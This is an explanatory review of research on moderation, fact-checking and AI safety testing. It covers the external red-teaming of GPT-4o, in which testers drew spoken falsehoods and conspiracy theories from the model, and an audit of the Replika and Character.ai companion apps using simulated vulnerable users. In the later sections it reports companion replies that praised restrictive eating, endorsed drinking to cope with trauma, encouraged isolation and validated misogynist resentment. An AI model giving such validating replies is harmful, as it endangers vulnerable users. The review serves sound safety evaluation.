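The moderators disagreed about how transparent they should be. They have good reason to keep some things secret, since abusive users could learn from a published list of banned words which ones to avoid. But that doesn't justify hiding a karma threshold from newcomers, who can do little to cheat it, or failing to tell people that a post was removed. Reddit is partly at fault, because the design of its app and site often made it harder for moderators to be open.

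Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, found that users who had read the guidelines or received a reason for a removal were more likely to consider it fair and to post again. Explanations therefore seem worth the effort, though they may not be the cause, since people who read the rules may already be more committed to the community.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 subreddits and found that they still differ widely in how they use the queue where they review reported posts. Reddit relies on moderators like these to carry out the promises its head office makes.

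### How fact-checkers work

Platforms have also relied on outside fact-checkers to identify false claims. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations and teams in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America to find out what the job involves. The interviews took place between November 2020 and September 2021 and lasted more than 90 minutes on average. Many participants shared their screens to demonstrate their tools.

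Earlier research had concentrated on fact-checkers and their editors. Juneja and Mitra identified six roles, which one person may combine:

| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Editors | Choose which claims to check and review the finished article |
| External fact-checkers | Monitor platforms and public figures, investigate claims and write the verdict |
| In-house fact-checkers | Correct a publication's own stories before they appear |
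| Investigators and researchers | Study long-running disinformation campaigns |
| Social media managers | Spread the finished fact-checks |
| Advocates | Press governments for better data, train journalists and build coalitions |

Editors prefer to check claims that come from prominent people, are spreading fast or could cause serious harm. They turn down opinions, which can't be checked against records, and often leave obscure falsehoods alone because a fact-check would publicise them. One participant said that fact-checking a post with a single share would only amplify it. An automated system that flags every false sentence would not help editors much to choose what to check.

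Finding claims is among the most tedious parts of fact-checking. Fact-checkers keep lists of repeat offenders, take tips from the public over WhatsApp and try one search phrase after another. Facebook's search let them filter posts by year but not by month, so they turned to outside tools. They had few ways to monitor private messaging apps or investigate false claims in videos and regional languages. In some countries, the government statistics they needed were out of date or did not exist.

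The fact-checkers were also sceptical of full automation, and wanted tools that explain their output and leave people in charge. An editor at The Washington Post estimated that automated alerts from Duke University had led to something worth checking about ten times in several years. These interviews predate ChatGPT, so the complaints are about older software. Fact-checkers probably still want explanations, because they have to show readers their evidence.

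Juneja then worked with PesaCheck to develop YouCred, a tool built around some of these needs. It generates YouTube search queries on topics that fact-checkers care about and gives them a place to label the videos it finds. PesaCheck used it for nine months, and Juneja reports that the staff found it useful. Organisations that didn't help design it might find it less suited to their work.

The fact-checkers depended heavily on the platforms they were checking, and some of that support has since ended. Many used CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public Facebook posts, which the company shut down in August 2024. Organisations with a Facebook partnership could also see a queue of suspicious posts that were gaining attention. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end those partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead.

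## From platforms to models: GPT-4o and AI companions

Juneja tests OpenAI's models as a member of the company's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts from many fields. Red teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the problems. Juneja tested GPT-4o, which takes in and produces text, images and sound. She focused on how it handled these kinds of input and on its speech-to-speech mode, in which a user talks to the model and hears it answer.

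### Testing GPT-4o for OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, lists Juneja among more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March to late June 2024. In the first of four phases, ten people tried single exchanges with an early version. Thirty people tested the next version, which had some safety measures, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. By the end, testers were holding live spoken conversations in the iPhone app. OpenAI built automated tests from their findings and sometimes used the findings to generate training data.

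Some testers got GPT-4o to repeat false statements aloud and produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew that its text models could do this, but the testers worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive when spoken, especially with emotion. OpenAI listed this among the risks for which it had not developed or finished safeguards.

It also rated the voice mode as low risk for persuasion, after a study of more than 3,800 people. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a human, and its live conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. But the study measured political preferences and compared the AI with human speakers. It did not test whether people believe a false claim more readily when they hear it than when they read it, which was closer to the testers' concern.

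The public cannot tell which of these findings, if any, came from Juneja. OpenAI pays network members, chooses who works on each project and requires non-disclosure agreements. Members can still publish their other research.

Juneja's audits of YouTube and Amazon did not need the companies' permission, so the researchers chose the questions and published what they found. But they could study only the finished products and could not make the companies change them. Invited testers see a model before the public does, while the developer is still working on its safeguards. In return, the company controls what they test and how much of their work becomes public. OpenAI describes its network of testers as a complement to third-party audits.

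OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the 2024 tests no longer describe what ChatGPT's users hear. Researchers still use the model as a tool.

In the tests, some early users had also talked to GPT-4o as if they shared a bond with it. OpenAI wanted more research on this, including by independent academics. Juneja's next project was about apps that encourage such bonds.

### Simulated users for Replika

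AI companions are chatbot apps sold as friends or romantic partners. Most earlier research on them relied on interviews, surveys and conversations that users chose to share. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Juneja and Lika Lomidze, also at Seattle University, instead had a language model play vulnerable users and talk to Replika. Replika is one of the oldest and largest of these apps.

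A $174,999 grant to Juneja, running from July 2025 to June 2027, supported the work. According to the National Science Foundation's *Exploring the Dynamics and Quality of Interactions with AI Companion Applications*, the audit is the second of three phases. The first uses interviews and social media posts to learn why people use companions and what goes wrong, and the third brings users together to help write design guidelines.

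Replika gives researchers no official access, so Juneja and Lomidze opened paid accounts and had a program operate them through a web browser. These are sock puppet accounts with a language model writing the messages. The paper cites the Amazon audit as a precedent for auditing without permission, along with two court rulings and a 2022 Justice Department policy on the main US hacking law. The rulings and policy may protect a researcher from prosecution, but a company can still close the accounts. Simulating users also has the advantage that no vulnerable person has to take part.

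The study used nine personas, fictional users played by a language model. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions (depression, generalized anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder). The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Three language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the best draft for each persona, which was always ChatGPT's.

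Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play all nine personas, partly because it rarely refused to discuss sensitive subjects. To check the personas, they had it fill in standard psychological questionnaires in character. Every persona scored above the cutoff. Both anxious personas scored 20 out of 21, and the two with post-traumatic stress scored 77 and 72 out of 80.

Juneja and Lomidze reasonably call this a sanity check, because a model that has just read a description of severe anxiety will naturally report severe anxiety on a questionnaire. The scores confirm that Gemini followed its instructions, but not that it talked like a patient. They also suggest that some of the personas were extreme cases.

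Each persona spent about 40 exchanges getting to know its Replika, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently from established ones. It then went through nine scenarios written by GPT-4o. Four were specific to its condition, and five were common to all the personas, such as sharing bank details or being unfaithful to a partner. There were 25 different scenarios across all the personas.

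*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2026) found that models tend to lose their character in long conversations. Juneja and Lomidze therefore added a module called PACE, which also runs on Gemini. Before each message went to Replika, PACE scored it from 0 to 1 on whether it sounded like the persona, fitted the scenario and followed from the conversation. If a message scored below 0.8, PACE sent it back for rewriting with a few suggestions, at most twice. PACE intervened on about a quarter of the messages. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 messages and approved of 88% to 96% of those PACE had accepted, depending on how strictly they counted.

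PACE also kept the personas on the risky subject. In one published example, the incel persona was arguing about whether to "cope" or "adapt", and PACE suggested returning to the betrayal in the scenario. A real person might have let the subject change, so the study can't show how well Replika's attempts to steer someone away from danger work.

### How Replika replied

The conversations contained 1,674 exchanges. GPT-5 labelled each persona message by the kind of risk it expressed, and each reply by its approach and whether it was harmful. It classed 90.9% of replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning Replika sympathised, agreed or reflected the persona's words back. Only 3.3% redirected the conversation, and 1.4% refused something or set a boundary.

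Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of replies were harmful. The rate varied widely between personas:

| Persona type | Harmful replies, all conversations | Average over its own four scenarios | Worst of those scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | 56% | 62.5% (two scenarios) |
| Post-traumatic stress | 14.5% | 23% | 56.2% (substance use) |
| Depression | 11.6% | 15% | 46.9% (withdrawal from other people) |
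| Incel | 7.5% | 16% | 31.2% (violent fantasy) |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | 0% | None |

Replika praised restrictive eating as discipline and supported drinking as a way to cope with trauma. It told a depressed persona that it needed nobody else, and it validated the incel persona's resentment of women. It did better with anxiety, where it gave harmful replies only in the common scenarios, and it gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts.

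Each persona appears to have gone through each scenario once, so each rate in the last column comes from only two conversations, or one for the incel persona. A bad turn early in a conversation could affect much of the rest. The zero for active suicidal thoughts is just as uncertain, so it is weak evidence that Replika handles such crises safely.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the study on Character.ai, collecting 1,586 exchanges, and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful. Character.ai's users choose from a large catalogue of characters, some designed to be cruel. The researchers picked two neutral ones, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, to make the comparison fairer, so the figure does not describe the catalogue as a whole.

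### Checking the percentages

The 15.2% figure does not match the paper's breakdown by persona, which adds up to 237 harmful replies out of 1,674, or 14.2%. The difference probably comes from double counting, because a persona's message could have several labels, for example if it expressed both a harmful belief and a risky plan. Counting each reply once for every label on the message before it gives 266 harmful replies out of 1,751, or 15.2%.

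Replika's replies were harmful in 127 of 193 cases (65.8%) after messages showing "risk intent", in which the persona planned something dangerous or asked for help with it. The paper wrongly describes 65.8% as the share of all harmful replies that followed such messages. That share is about 54%.

A more serious problem is that the paper gives little evidence of how accurate GPT-5's labels are. The researchers labelled 250 replies by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.8%. But if only about 14% of replies are harmful, a program that always answered "not harmful" would be right about 86% of the time. The labels for Replika's approach look worse. GPT-5 matched the researchers on 84% of a sample of 100, but a program that always answered "supportive" would match them on about 91% if the sample resembled the full set.

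The paper should have reported precision (how many of the replies GPT-5 flagged were really harmful) and recall (how many of the harmful replies it flagged) for the harm labels, as it did for PACE. GPT-5 and the researchers disagreed on 33 of the 250 replies, and at its usual rate GPT-5 would have flagged about 35. The true rate of harm in the sample could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 27%, if every one was a miss. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed from the published figures.

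The definition of harm is also broad, since GPT-5's instructions counted a reply as harmful if it did not challenge a harmful belief. A vaguely sympathetic answer could therefore get the same label as outright encouragement. GPT-5 evidently applied this rule loosely, because it passed about 86% of Replika's supportive replies to harmful beliefs. It passed only 65% of Character.ai's. Some of the gap between the apps may therefore come from how GPT-5 interpreted an ambiguous rule, and the paper reports no separate hand check of the Character.ai labels.

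### Language models as judges

Other evidence on using AI models as judges is mixed. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had 20 models sort 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit into eight kinds of harm and a "no harm" category. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 86%. GPT-5 was not among the 20, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 83% and wrongly flagged 26% of the safe conversations as harmful. For manipulation, every model's precision was below 80%.

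These conversations were unusually hard to judge because Ren and colleagues kept only those that at least four of six smaller models had flagged as unsafe. False alarms should therefore be less common in ordinary chat. But their one human annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they are.

Fiction caused some of the false alarms. Ren and colleagues describe a role-played horror scene that some models classed as physical aggression. This matters for the companion study because one scenario, a sexual role-play that turns violent, produced about 70 of Replika's 237 harmful replies. Some readers will think continuing such a scene harms nobody, and without those replies the overall rate would be closer to 10%.

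These rates don't measure how often Replika harms its actual users, because the scenarios were designed to provoke harmful replies. The paper gives no separate figure for the introductory conversations, but its scenario percentages are all consistent with 16 exchanges per persona in each scenario. If that number is right, 233 of the 1,296 scenario replies were harmful (18%), compared with about four of the 378 introductory replies (1%). More small talk would therefore have lowered the overall rate. The scenario rates are more useful to a company because they show which subjects need work.

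### Why test whole conversations?

Juneja and Lomidze argue that safety tests based on single prompts miss harm that develops over a conversation. The same validating reply may be kind to someone who had a bad day at work but dangerous to someone who says they plan to stop eating. Companions also use what a user has already told them, so a prompt sent from a new account may get a different answer than it would from a long-time user.

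The argument is convincing, but their study did not test it. They did not compare the conversations with single prompts or report whether harm became more common later in a conversation. GPT-5 judged each reply using the scenario and the preceding message, but without the rest of the conversation.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison, using ten language models instead of companion apps. They created 1,300 combinations of user, companion character and scenario, and tested each at four conversation lengths. On average, 9.8% of conversations with one exchange were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations, the model's first reply was safe, so a test of only that reply would have missed them.

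It is less clear that a model becomes more likely to give an unsafe reply as a conversation goes on, because seven replies also give it seven chances to fail. If each reply had failed independently at the model's one-exchange rate, more than 40% of the long conversations would have been unsafe, well above the 28.1% that Liao and colleagues found. Longer tests are worth running either way, but a model that becomes less safe after several turns needs different training from one that has a small chance of failing at every turn.

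### Proposals for design and training

Juneja and Lomidze want companions to express more than warmth, including concern, hesitation and disagreement. They also recommend that when a companion detects signs of risk, it stop mirroring the user and instead gently challenge them, set a boundary or change the subject.

Their data better support the second proposal. They link the harm to Replika's narrow emotional range, because an emotion classifier found that curiosity was dominant in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, with almost no disapproval. But the safer replies had a similar tone. Curiosity was the main emotion in 70% of the replies that redirected the conversation, and caring was the most common in those that set a boundary, so a companion can apparently stay warm while refusing to go along with a dangerous plan.

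For training, they suggest using the harmful replies as examples of what a model should avoid. A developer could pair each with a better answer and train the model to prefer the better one, or use the harm classifier to penalise bad replies during reinforcement learning. The paper describes the classifier as compatible with methods built for "verifiable" rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, but a harm label is much less certain. A model trained on GPT-5's labels would also learn GPT-5's mistakes, and might start interrupting harmless fiction or expressions of ordinary sadness. Developers should measure the classifier's precision and recall before training with it.

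Liao and colleagues tried a related idea. They trained a filter called CompanionGuard on failures from their simulated conversations, then tested it on the real conversations in AICompanionBench. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe conversations, which combines precision and recall, was 59 out of 100, compared with 30 for the general-purpose filter they started from. Training on simulated conversations can evidently help a filter recognise harm in real ones, though 59 is too low for a company to rely on the filter alone.
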